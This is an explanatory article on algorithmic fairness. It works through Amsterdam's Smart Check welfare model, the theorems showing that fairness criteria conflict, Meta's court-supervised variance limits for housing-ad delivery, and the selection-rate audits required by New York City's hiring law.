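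After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still treat intersecting groups such as migrant women unfairly.

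### The pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The biases reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse reports that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account of its accuracy is secure if, as Lighthouse reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, because the city could not then compare the two on the same applications.

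Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% excess would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

The applicants also differed from the cases used in training. Lighthouse suggests that the 0.56 threshold was too low for a population in which far fewer people deserved investigation, and that a higher one would have prevented the excess flags. The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain. A fairness measurement depends on both the model and the people it is applied to, so weights that balance wrongful flags among one year's applicants may overcorrect among the next year's.

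In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city then returned to screening by caseworkers, although it had found that they were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that this was "a bit like no decision".

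### Splitting the gap in flags

A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its true and false positive rates. Write p for the base rate, T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate:

selection rate = p × T + (1 − p) × F

To compare groups a and b, imagine that the model kept group a's base rate but treated its members with group b's error rates. Group a's selection rate would then be p_a × T_b + (1 − p_a) × F_b. Adding and subtracting this imagined rate splits the gap between the groups into three parts:

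selection gap = p_a × (T_a − T_b) + (1 − p_a) × (F_a − F_b) + (p_a − p_b) × (T_b − F_b)

The first part comes from unequal true positive rates and the second from unequal false positive rates. The third would remain even if both rates were equal across groups. It depends on how much the base rates differ and on how well the decision separates people who have the outcome from people who don't.

For Smart Check, let a be the non-Dutch applicants and b the Dutch ones. Dividing the share of each group wrongly flagged by its false positive rate gives the share that did not deserve investigation, which is 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0% for Dutch ones. The base rates are therefore about 59.7% and 47.0%. Correct flags make up 53.04 − 17.68 = 35.36% of the non-Dutch group, so its true positive rate is 35.36 / 59.7 = 59.2%. The same calculation gives 44.4%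 for the Dutch group.

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | 0.597 × (0.592 − 0.444) | 8.8 |
| False positive rates | 0.403 × (0.439 − 0.259) | 7.3 |
| Base rates | (0.597 − 0.470) × (0.444 − 0.259) | 2.4 |
| Total | | 18.5 |

Like the split of Berkeley's admissions gap, this one depends on a choice of weights. Swapping the roles of the groups changes the three parts to 7.0, 9.5 and 1.9 points. Either way, nearly all of the gap comes from unequal error rates. The model was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, whether or not they deserved it. If it had flagged non-Dutch applicants at the same rates as Dutch applicants with the same label, the gap in flag rates would have been about 2 points.

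### Why parity and equal error rates conflict

The same identity proves that parity and equal error rates are incompatible in most useful models. Suppose that both hold. The selection gap is then zero, and so are the first two parts on the right, which leaves:

(p_a − p_b) × (T − F) = 0

If the base rates differ, T must equal F. People who have the outcome and people who don't then have the same chance of selection, so the decision carries no information about the outcome.

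Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with their invented bank, where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young ones repay their mortgages on time. The table compares three ways of choosing applicants. Where the two groups' rates differ, the rate for experienced workers comes first.

| What is equal | Selection rates | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30% for both | 30% for both | 30% for both |
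| Error rates only | 43% and 34% | 70% for both | 30% for both |
| Selection and true positive rates | 30% for both | 70% for both | 10% and 26% |

The first bank's choices are no better than random. The second has a selection gap of 0.233 × 0.4, or about 9 points, which comes entirely from the difference in base rates. The third closes that gap by rejecting many more of the experienced workers who will not repay, but only slightly more of the young workers who will not repay.

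Bargh and colleagues also explain the conflict geometrically. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, all the points that give a group a 30% selection rate lie on a straight line. The line slopes down because a bank that makes more false positives must make fewer true positives to keep the same total. Its slope is −(1 − p)/p, where p is the group's base rate, which gives −2 for experienced workers and −9 for young ones. Because the slopes differ, the two lines cross only once, at the point where both rates are 30%, which is the result of the lottery.

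Near misses are possible. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a version of the result for approximate fairness, which for a yes/no decision is:

|T − F| ≤ (selection gap + larger of the two error-rate gaps) / |p_a − p_b|

The more informative the decision is, the larger these gaps must be. For the bank, a model with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% must have gaps that add up to at least 9 points. For Smart Check, where T − F was only 0.185 among Dutch applicants and 0.153 among non-Dutch ones, the minimum total is 2.4 points. Its actual gaps were 18.5 and 18.0 points, which together are about 15 times the minimum. The theorem therefore cannot explain most of the disparity, although the city may not have been able to reach the minimum with its 15 features.

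### Calibration and COMPAS

A third criterion, calibration, conflicts with each of the other two. A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability in every group. For example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group have the outcome.

The best-known dispute over calibration concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who did to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, since defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups.

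Both could be right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that, when base rates differ, a calibrated score can have equal error rates only if it predicts perfectly. Matsui Smola and Smola recover this result and extend it. They show that, when base rates differ:

| Pair of criteria | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Parity and equal error rates | Only scores with no information about the outcome |
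| Equal error rates and calibration | Only perfect scores |
| Parity and calibration | None |

The last row is the easiest to prove. A calibrated score's average within each group equals that group's base rate. Parity makes the averages equal, so the base rates would have to be equal too.

For the second row, suppose people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups. The groups' average scores then differ by (p_a − p_b) × D, where D is the average score of people with the outcome minus the average score of people without it. Calibration requires the averages to differ by p_a − p_b, so D must be 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, D can be 1 only if everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

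Yes/no decisions have a similar conflict, which Alexandra Chouldechova described in 2017. If two groups have the same error rates, flags are more often correct in the group with the higher base rate. If Smart Check had had the same error rates for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, 28% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. The gap in false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong, would have grown from 6 percentage points to 11.

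The city's own measure has a similar effect. The share of a group wrongly flagged is its selection rate times its false discovery rate, so when those shares are equal, the group flagged at a higher rate must have a lower false discovery rate. This is probably why the gap in false discovery rates grew after the reweighting.

### Gaps can shrink together

These theorems rule out closing every gap completely, but reducing bias by one definition does not always increase it by another. Lighthouse claims that it does, comparing fairness to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". The city's own figures include counterexamples.

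Suppose better information had allowed the model to correct a random half of its mistakes in each group. Or suppose the city had cancelled a random 35% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, reducing their selection rate to the Dutch level. The table shows the absolute size of each gap in percentage points.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Half the mistakes corrected | 35% of non-Dutch flags cancelled |
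|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 15.6 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Share of group wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Correcting mistakes shrinks every gap. Cancelling flags achieves exact parity and brings the error rates closer together, but it leaves the false discovery rates unchanged because it removes right and wrong flags in the same proportion. Its drawbacks are that the city would catch fewer errors and would treat people differently because of their nationality.

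A method that ignores nationality can also shrink several gaps at once. Cancelling half of all flags at random would have halved the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, but also the number of errors the city caught. Matsui Smola and Smola use the same technique in a proof, starting with features that give equal error rates and replacing them with a constant for a random fraction of people. The selection gap and the predictive signal then shrink in proportion, while the error rates stay equal.

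A trade-off is forced only at the frontier, where no available model can improve one quantity without worsening another. Most models probably haven't reached it. Matsui Smola and Smola tested three kinds of method for learning fair features on the Adult data, COMPAS and Californian income data. Most of the resulting models fell well short of the theoretical limit, so the theorem allowed more fairness, more predictive signal or both. An agency that finds two gaps in its model should therefore look for better data and methods before concluding that it must choose which one to reduce.

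### The Pokémon theorem

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that an auditor who checks any finite list of criteria can still miss something. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan, "Gotta catch 'em all."

The proof treats each criterion as a comparison of averages. The auditor chooses a function of people's data, calculates its average in each group and checks whether the two averages are equal. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people whom the model selects and 0 for everyone else.

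A small example shows how a difference can escape. Suppose that there are three possible scores:

| Score | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | −20 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | +40 |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | −20 |

These groups satisfy one possible criterion, equal average scores, since both average 0.5. The auditor can find a criterion they violate by using the column of differences as the function. Its average is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × (−20) = 16 in group A and −8 in group B. The two groups' averages of such a function are equal only if every difference is zero.

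The general proof extends this argument to richer data. If the groups satisfy every criterion on the list but their data still differ, that difference can be used to define a new criterion that they violate. Adding this criterion to the list doesn't solve the problem, because other groups could satisfy the longer list and still differ. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

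The result is weaker than the claim that "no checklist certifies fairness", partly because a short list of checks can prove some properties. In the example with three scores, two groups with equal shares at scores 0 and 0.5 must also have equal shares at 1, so two checks prove parity. For a yes/no decision, one check is enough. The theorem applies when the auditor wants to rule out every difference in data with unlimited possible patterns, such as exact incomes.

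A violated criterion may also have no moral importance. Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, including a difference in the average number of registered addresses that has no effect on anyone's benefits. An auditor who can explain why five particular criteria matter in a given case has no reason to abandon them just because a sixth exists.

Long lists of criteria do help in practice. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the largest difference a well-chosen list can miss shrinks as the list grows, provided the groups' differences are not concentrated in rare patterns. In the COMPAS data, just two of the best criteria left a difference too small to measure. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that auditors should choose criteria with the people affected in mind. For example, a court might put equal error rates first, while an employer might care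 more about selecting from each group at the same rate.

### Perfect predictions or biased labels

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro argued that demographic parity is the wrong target. Like Dwork and colleagues, they objected that it permits the careless employer. They also objected that it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They proposed equal error rates instead, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. Their method uses a separate, partly randomized threshold for each group to find the most accurate decisions with equal error rates.

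The objection is especially strong for punitive decisions. If the base rates above were correct, a perfect version of Smart Check would flag 59.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 47.0% of Dutch ones. To reach parity, the city would have to investigate about 13 honest people among every 100 Dutch applicants, ignore about 13 real errors among every 100 non-Dutch applicants, or do some of each. None of this would help honest non-Dutch applicants, because the perfect model would never flag them.

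Parity's effect on accuracy is harder to judge for real models, which are far from perfect. If a group's selection rate differs from its base rate by 5 points, at least 5% of the decisions about it must be wrong. Under parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 12.7 points here. The first version of Smart Check misclassified 42% of non-Dutch applicants and 40% of Dutch ones, a total of 82 points. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have produced slightly fewer mistakes for that group. Parity might still have made such a model less accurate, but the model already made so many errors that it mattered little that parity rules out a perfect predictor.

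Defenders of parity reply that the "perfect" predictor repeats any errors in the labels. Suppose that 47.0% of applicants in both groups deserved investigation, and that caseworkers wrongly labeled another 12.7% of non-Dutch applicants as deserving it. A model that reproduced these labels exactly would pass every test of equal error rates, because its measured true positive rate would be 100% and its measured false positive rate 0% in both groups. Yet it would flag 24% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't deserve investigation (12.7 / 53.0) and none of the Dutch ones. A parity check would find the 12.7-point gap in flagging rates because it doesn't use the labels.

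Errors in the recorded outcome do not affect parity, which the handbook lists as an advantage. Amsterdam's reweighting, by contrast, relied on the labels both to train the model and to count its wrongful flags. If the labels were biased, the city could have equalised the measured burden of wrongful flags across groups while the real burden remained unequal.

It is unknown whether the labels were biased. They could have been, because the labelling was subjective, but the city's test of its caseworkers found more wrongful flags for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch ones, the opposite of what this example assumes. That test is only partly reassuring, because it also depended on staff judgements about who deserved investigation.

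The difference in base rates could have arisen without any wrong labels. If the figures come from past investigations, they describe only people whom caseworkers chose to have investigated. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, investigators would find errors in a smaller share of the Dutch cases, even if errors were equally common among all applicants. This would fit the finding that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

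We cannot tell from a parity gap which of these explanations is correct. Hilde Weerts reached a similar conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, described in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. Fairness methods can measure how much more often an algorithm selects one group, but they cannot establish whether there is a good reason for the difference or which population to compare. Weerts also criticises developers who simply add equal selection as a constraint, because there are "a billion ways to achieve that" and many have nothing to do with why equal selection was wanted.

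A city in Amsterdam's position could learn more by investigating a random sample of applications and having two employees label each one without knowing the applicant's nationality. Random sampling would remove the effect of caseworkers' choices about whom to investigate, and disagreement between the employees would show how subjective the labels are. If the base rates still differed, the case for accepting unequal selection rates would be stronger. If the difference disappeared, an accurate model would come close to parity without any constraint.

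## A legal limit on divergence: Meta's housing ads

A legal limit on divergence can still allow an ad to exclude an entire group. From 2023 until June 2026, a court-approved settlement required Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to limit the difference between the audience eligible to see a US housing ad and the audience that saw it. Meta measured this difference as a total variation distance, which it called "variance". Most ads had to meet the main limit of 10%. An independent audit found that Meta's system brought the two audiences closer together, but that ads also reached fewer people.

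### The case against Meta

An advertiser placing a housing ad on Facebook first chooses whom to target, for example adults who live near a certain city. Meta's delivery algorithm then selects which of those people see the ad, partly by predicting who will click on it. Even if the advertiser targets everyone in an area, the algorithm may show the ad mostly to one group.

US housing officials filed a complaint about both stages in 2018, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022. It accused Meta of deliberately designing algorithms that relied on protected characteristics and of running algorithms that affected groups differently. That same day, the two sides filed a settlement they had already negotiated. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denies any wrongdoing, and the court made no finding of liability.

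Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054. It also stopped using a tool that let housing advertisers find people who resembled their existing customers, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for the delivery stage. In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets for the system. That agreement extended court oversight to 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

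Meta explains that it already banned discriminatory ads and had removed targeting by gender, age and zip code for certain ads, but that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw them. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) adds that outside researchers had begun to raise concerns about ad delivery. The settlement covered only housing, but Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that it would extend the system to employment and credit ads.

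### How the system changes who sees an ad

The settlement defines a housing ad's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who has seen the housing ad. The system measures the make-up of both audiences by sex and estimated race, and is designed to bring the actual audience's make-up closer to that of the eligible audience.

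It does this by changing bids. Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads that target that person. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the formula that determines the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 2, an estimated action rate of 0.01 for a particular person and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.03, so it loses to a rival ad worth 0.032. If too few people like this person have seen the housing ad, the system might multiply its bid by 1.2. The total value rises to 0.034 and the ad wins.

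A machine-learning model receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance measurement, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. The system doesn't look up the person's sex or race, so this can presumably work only if the summary contains stand-ins for them. Such stand-ins can also cause the skewed delivery that the system is meant to correct.

### Variance as total variation distance

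The formula for variance is:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share of g − delivered share of g|, summed over all groups g

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad is delivered 40% to men and 60% to women, its variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race, with four racial categories: White, African American, Hispanic and other. The measure is unrelated to variance in statistics, which is an average squared deviation.

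The settlement calls the measure the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance. This name is also correct, because the earth mover's distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences when every pair of groups is one unit apart. Suppose four groups make up 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the eligible audience, but 65%, 17%, 12% and 6% of the delivered one. The first group has a surplus of 10 points, and the others have shortfalls of 3, 3 and 4. Matching the audiences requires moving at least 10 points between groups, and half the sum of the absolute differences is also 10.

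Demographic parity compares how often each group receives a decision, whereas variance compares the make-up of two audiences. Bayes' rule connects them:

delivered share of g / eligible share of g = delivery rate of g / overall delivery rate

When the shares match, both sides equal 1 for every group, so zero variance is equivalent to demographic parity, just as proportional representation is in admissions. Meta counts ad impressions (single displays of an ad), so the delivery rate here is the fraction of a group's ad impressions that come from this ad.

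### What a 10% limit permits

An ad with a variance of 10% can be far from parity. In the example with equal numbers of men and women, men's delivery rate is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 times the overall rate and women's is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 times. The ratio of men's rate to women's is 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a rough warning sign in hiring.

The limit is even weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the eligible audience and never sees the ad, its share falls by 10 points and everyone else's rises by 10. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%, so the ad passes. For each limit, the table shows the lowest allowed ratio of a group's delivery rate to everyone else's.

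| Group's share of the eligible audience | Lowest ratio at a 5% limit | Lowest ratio at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0 |

For two groups, where e is the eligible share of one of them, the relationship is:

variance = e × (1 − e) × (gap in delivery rates / overall delivery rate)

The factor e × (1 − e) is 0.25 when the groups are equally large but 0.09 when one group is 10% of the audience. The same variance therefore allows a much larger relative gap when one group is small.

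The consultancy Guidehouse, which reviewed Meta's compliance, created a test population in which about 11% of people were African American by Meta's method of estimating race. If an ad's eligible audience had the same make-up, African Americans' share of impressions could fall from 11% to 1% without breaking the 10% limit, which would make their delivery rate about a twelfth of everyone else's.

Variance has an advantage over the plain gap in delivery rates because a single ad accounts for very few of the ads that people see. If an ad made up 0.08% of men's impressions and 0.12% of women's, the gap would be only 0.04 percentage points, which looks like parity. With equal group sizes, the variance would be 10%, because its formula divides the gap by the overall rate. A regulator could keep this advantage and protect small groups by also setting a minimum ratio of delivered share to eligible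 share for each group.

### The targets and the verified results

Under the settlement, Meta and the Justice Department set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance of at most 10% or at most 5%, rather than requiring every ad to meet the limit. The table gives these targets and the results for two periods in 2024, taken from the June and October editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

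| Housing ads | Variance measured by | Limit | Target coverage | January–April | May–August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| | Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
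| | Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, although its smallest margin was 1.3 percentage points. From May to August, 14.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions still had a race variance above 10%. The targets did not limit how far the variance of those ads could exceed 10%.

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid it, and the Justice Department approved it. Every four months, Meta gave Guidehouse each ad's total impressions by group, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage. Its results matched Meta's exactly. In the June report, Guidehouse noted that Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category. Meta still met the targets when Guidehouse included those ads.

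These checks show that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but they are weaker evidence that the impression counts were right. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads, had no privileged access to Meta's internal data and received no information about costs.

### Estimated race and measurement error

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but doesn't store their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and the area where they live to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability for that group is above 50%.

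Errors in these estimates can make variance look smaller than it is. Suppose an eligible audience is half group A and half group B, and the method classifies 80% of each group correctly. If 40% of an ad's impressions go to group A, group A's measured share will be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. Its measured share of the eligible audience will be 50%, so the measured variance will be 6% instead of 10%. At the same accuracy, an ad with a measured variance of exactly 10% would have a true variance of 16.7%, and one group's delivery rate would be half the other's.

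This calculation assumes that the method is equally accurate for people who see the ad and people who don't. That may be false, because the method uses location and an ad may reach some neighbourhoods more than others. The measured variance could then be too high or too low.

The average variance also depends on the probability cut-off, and it fell when Guidehouse raised the cut-off from 50% to 60% on its test data. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice of cut-off because 50% to 60% is a common range in financial services.

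Meta also adds random noise to the racial totals to protect users' privacy. When Guidehouse had Meta process the same test data 30 times, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%. Noise alone could therefore determine whether that ad passed, so a single measurement can be poor evidence about a particular ad. The noise matters little for Meta's overall compliance, however. Across all the test ads, the average variance was 6.37% with noise and 6.41% without it, and coverage changed by less than one percentage point.

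Sampling also adds uncertainty. Meta estimates each eligible audience from about 6,000 users, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points for a group that makes up half the audience. Guidehouse considers 385 users enough because they give a margin of 5 points. But the stricter variance limit is also 5 points, so a sample that small can't reliably show whether an ad meets the limit. In practice, more than 99.9% of the samples from May to August 2024 had at least three-quarters of the requested users.

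### The baseline population and the unit of counting

A small variance means an ad's audience resembles the baseline, so the variance depends on who is in the baseline. Under the settlement, the baseline is the people the advertiser targeted. If a landlord targets an area where 90% of users are White, an ad with 90% of its impressions among White users has a variance of zero.

The settlement separately bans targeting options that describe protected groups or are closely connected to them. Advertisers can still choose locations and upload lists of named people, as Imana and colleagues did for their audit. If a list is mostly men, the Variance Reduction System will steer delivery toward a mostly male audience.

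The baseline also gives more weight to people who see more ads. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible to see an ad, and in a month each man sees 100 ads of any kind and each woman sees 300. Women then make up 75% of the baseline. If 30 women and 10 men each see the ad once, its variance is zero, although a woman is three times as likely as a man to see it.

This weighting is defensible because someone who spends more time on Facebook has more chances to see any ad, so an ad shown at random would reach the groups in these proportions. But a regulator who wants people to have equal access to housing should count people instead of impressions, since someone who rarely logs in may need a home just as much.

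Counting impressions creates another problem, because one person can see the same ad several times. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, which has zero variance if men and women each make up half the baseline. They recommend measuring variance by reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

None of these baselines accounts for people's interest in the ad. As with the welfare and lending models, groups may differ in a relevant way, so equal delivery may send some ads to people who don't want them. In Meta's academic paper about the system, Mashayekhi (2023) observes that even experts have struggled to define fairness in particular contexts. Predicted clicks are a questionable measure of interest in housing, since a person's past behaviour partly depends on which homes they had the chance to see.

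*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends that platforms ask users what economic opportunities they want to see instead of predicting which ones are relevant. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for ads about housing, jobs and credit. Either change would give users more control but would not guarantee parity, because advertisers' bids and users' time online could still differ between groups.

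### Counting ads instead of impressions

Coverage counts every ad equally once it has enough impressions, so an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. The race target allows 19% of larger ads to exceed the 10% limit. If Meta chose the biggest campaigns to exceed the limit, far more than 19% of impressions could come from ads that exceed it.

Imana and colleagues estimated how much difference this could make. They used about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions, because Meta publishes spending and audience figures for political ads. Exempting a random 19% of the ads would leave about 19% of impressions outside the limit, but exempting the largest 19% would leave out 78.9%. Under the 5% race limit, which 39% of larger ads may exceed, the share of impressions outside the limit could reach 90.3%.

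This shows what the terms allow and is not evidence that Meta favoured large advertisers. Housing ads may also have a different distribution of sizes. A regulator could easily close the gap by setting separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns, as Imana and colleagues recommend. The reviewer could also compare the sizes of ads that pass and ads that fail.

### An independent test with paired ads

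Imana and colleagues tested the system itself by running each ad twice, once with the system and once without it. They turned it on by labelling the ad as housing. Real housing ads must carry that label, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They expected that, without the system, the hair ad would reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly White men.

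They drew audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Because Meta doesn't report the race of people who see an ad, they arranged the audiences so that they could infer race from location. The six ads, two characteristics and three repetitions gave 36 pairs, 18 for race and 18 for gender. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received at least 1,100 impressions.

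Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of all the ads that ran with the system. This gave a baseline of 42% Black and 58% White, and 45% men and 55% women. They attribute the uneven splits to Meta being able to match some groups on the voter lists to accounts more often than others.

| Variance from the estimated baseline | Without the system | With the system |
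|---|---|---|
| Race, 18 pairs | Above 10% in all 18 | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Gender, 18 pairs | Below 5% in 15 | Lower still in some pairs |

The method is partly circular because the baseline is an average of the same results it is used to judge. If the system had consistently shown ads to too many White users, the baseline would have included the same error. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the system makes delivery consistent than that it reaches the correct target.

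The change in delivery was still large. Without the system, Black users received 60–65% of the hair ad's impressions, compared with 43–44% when the same ad ran as a housing ad. Even if the true baseline were 50%, the ad's variance would have fallen from 10–15% to 6–7%.

Imana and colleagues also ran the hair ad with the labels for employment and credit, categories where Meta had applied the system voluntarily and had no legal targets. Black users received 55–60% of impressions, and the variance stayed above 10% in every case. The test repeated only one ad on three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker.

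### Fewer people and higher costs

Across the 36 pairs, the system reduced average reach by 9.82% and raised the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Every ad had the same budget, so the higher cost largely follows from the lower reach. Reach probably fell because the system lowers bids for people who would have been cheap to reach and raises them for people who cost more.

Each pair used two separate audiences to stop the ads from competing with each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore have affected one ad more than the other. This makes any single pair unreliable, but these differences should partly cancel out across 36 pairs.

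Lower reach is especially harmful if the disadvantaged group doesn't gain anything. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. If an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men from an evenly split audience, cutting the number of women to 400 would produce parity without reaching any more men. Variance doesn't show this, because it uses only each group's share. Variance would also stay the same if the ad then lost half its viewers in both groups.

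Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair ad. In four, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching increase in the other. This is evidence that levelling down happens, but a single ad cannot show how common it is. The researchers suggest requiring that the system not reduce an ad's total impressions, or having Meta bear part of the cost.

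They also tested a simpler alternative to Meta's system, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Intervening in ad delivery therefore does not have to reduce reach.

But budget-splitting can't yet replace the system. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach than others. Most advertisers also don't know their audience's race, and the settlement stopped Meta from offering housing advertisers options to target by race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf using its own estimates of race. Errors in those estimates would then affect both how Meta spent the money and how it measured the result.

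### After June 2026

The settlement's four-year term ended on 27 June 2026, and there is no sign of an extension. Meta's duties under the settlement and the court's power to enforce them lasted only for that term. The latest reviewer's report on the U.S. Department of Justice's page for the case dates from December 2024, but the department has not updated that page since January 2025.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the Variance Reduction System. On 1 August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a Meta help page that still covered special categories for housing, employment and financial ads. Advertisers activated the system by labelling an ad as housing, but the page doesn't mention the system.

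The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The Justice Department permanently gave up its claims about the company's conduct before the settlement, but its promise not to file new lawsuits over the same allegations lasted only as long as the agreement. The department could now sue over later conduct, but the 10% limit and the coverage targets would bind Meta only if a court or a new agreement imposed them.

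## Selection-rate audits and sampling error: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish how often their automated hiring tools select people of each sex and race. The law sets no limit on the differences, unlike Meta's settlement. It uses the selection-rate ratio, a measure federal agencies adopted in 1978. Auditors calculate this ratio from a sample of applicants, and many samples are too small to distinguish parity from a substantial gap. With 100 applicants from each of two groups, auditors can find equal selection rates even when the true rates are ten percentage points apart.

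### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted common guidelines for judging tests and other ways of choosing employees. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately harms a race, sex or ethnic group.

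Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting produced an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small, agencies can look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

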